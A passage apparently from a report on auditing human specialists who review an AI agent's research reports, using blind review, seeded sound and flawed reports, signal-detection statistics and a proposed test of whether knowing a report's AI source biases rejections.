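3. She reads the report without knowing who or what produced it. She accepts or rejects it and names the exact fault behind any rejection.
4. The coordinator reveals the source and lists every experiment, including those the report left out. She may change her verdict if she gives a reason that someone else can check.
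5. She then consults a separate AI, which shows her evidence and arguments for both answers but no verdict. She records her final decision.
6. After the last report, the coordinator privately shows her how many sound reports she rejected and how many flawed ones she accepted.

The sound reports matter as much as the flawed ones. Suppose two specialists complete the audit and 80% of the agent's reports are sound.

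| | First specialist | Second specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports rejected (of 20) | 15 | 19 |
| Sound reports rejected (of 20) | 6 | 12 |
| Discrimination ($d'$) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Response bias ($c$) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the agent's report is sound if she accepts it | 92% | 97% |
| Chance that the agent's report is sound if she rejects it | 62% | 72% |

An audit with only planted errors would make the second specialist look excellent and miss the 12 sound reports she rejected. Her acceptance is strong evidence for the agent's result, but her rejection only lowers the chance that it is sound from 80% to 72%. Even if the first specialist rejects the report, it is more likely to be sound than not. Before discarding the result, the laboratory should therefore test the fault that either specialist names or ask a panel whose members have no competing tools.

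The second specialist may lean towards rejection because she is cautious rather than because she feels threatened. To check, the coordinator could reveal the source from the start for a random half of the reports. If specialists reject more sound AI reports when they know the source, but not more sound human ones, knowing that a report came from AI is affecting their judgment. This comparison needs many specialists, because 20 sound reports are too few to measure one person's acceptance rate precisely. A specialist who accepts 14 of the 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

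The audit's seeded reports also take a specialist 20 hours to review, at half an hour each, so a laboratory might spread them over a year among her ordinary reviews. The laboratory should also keep her individual scores from her managers and colleagues, because the audit itself could otherwise threaten her standing.
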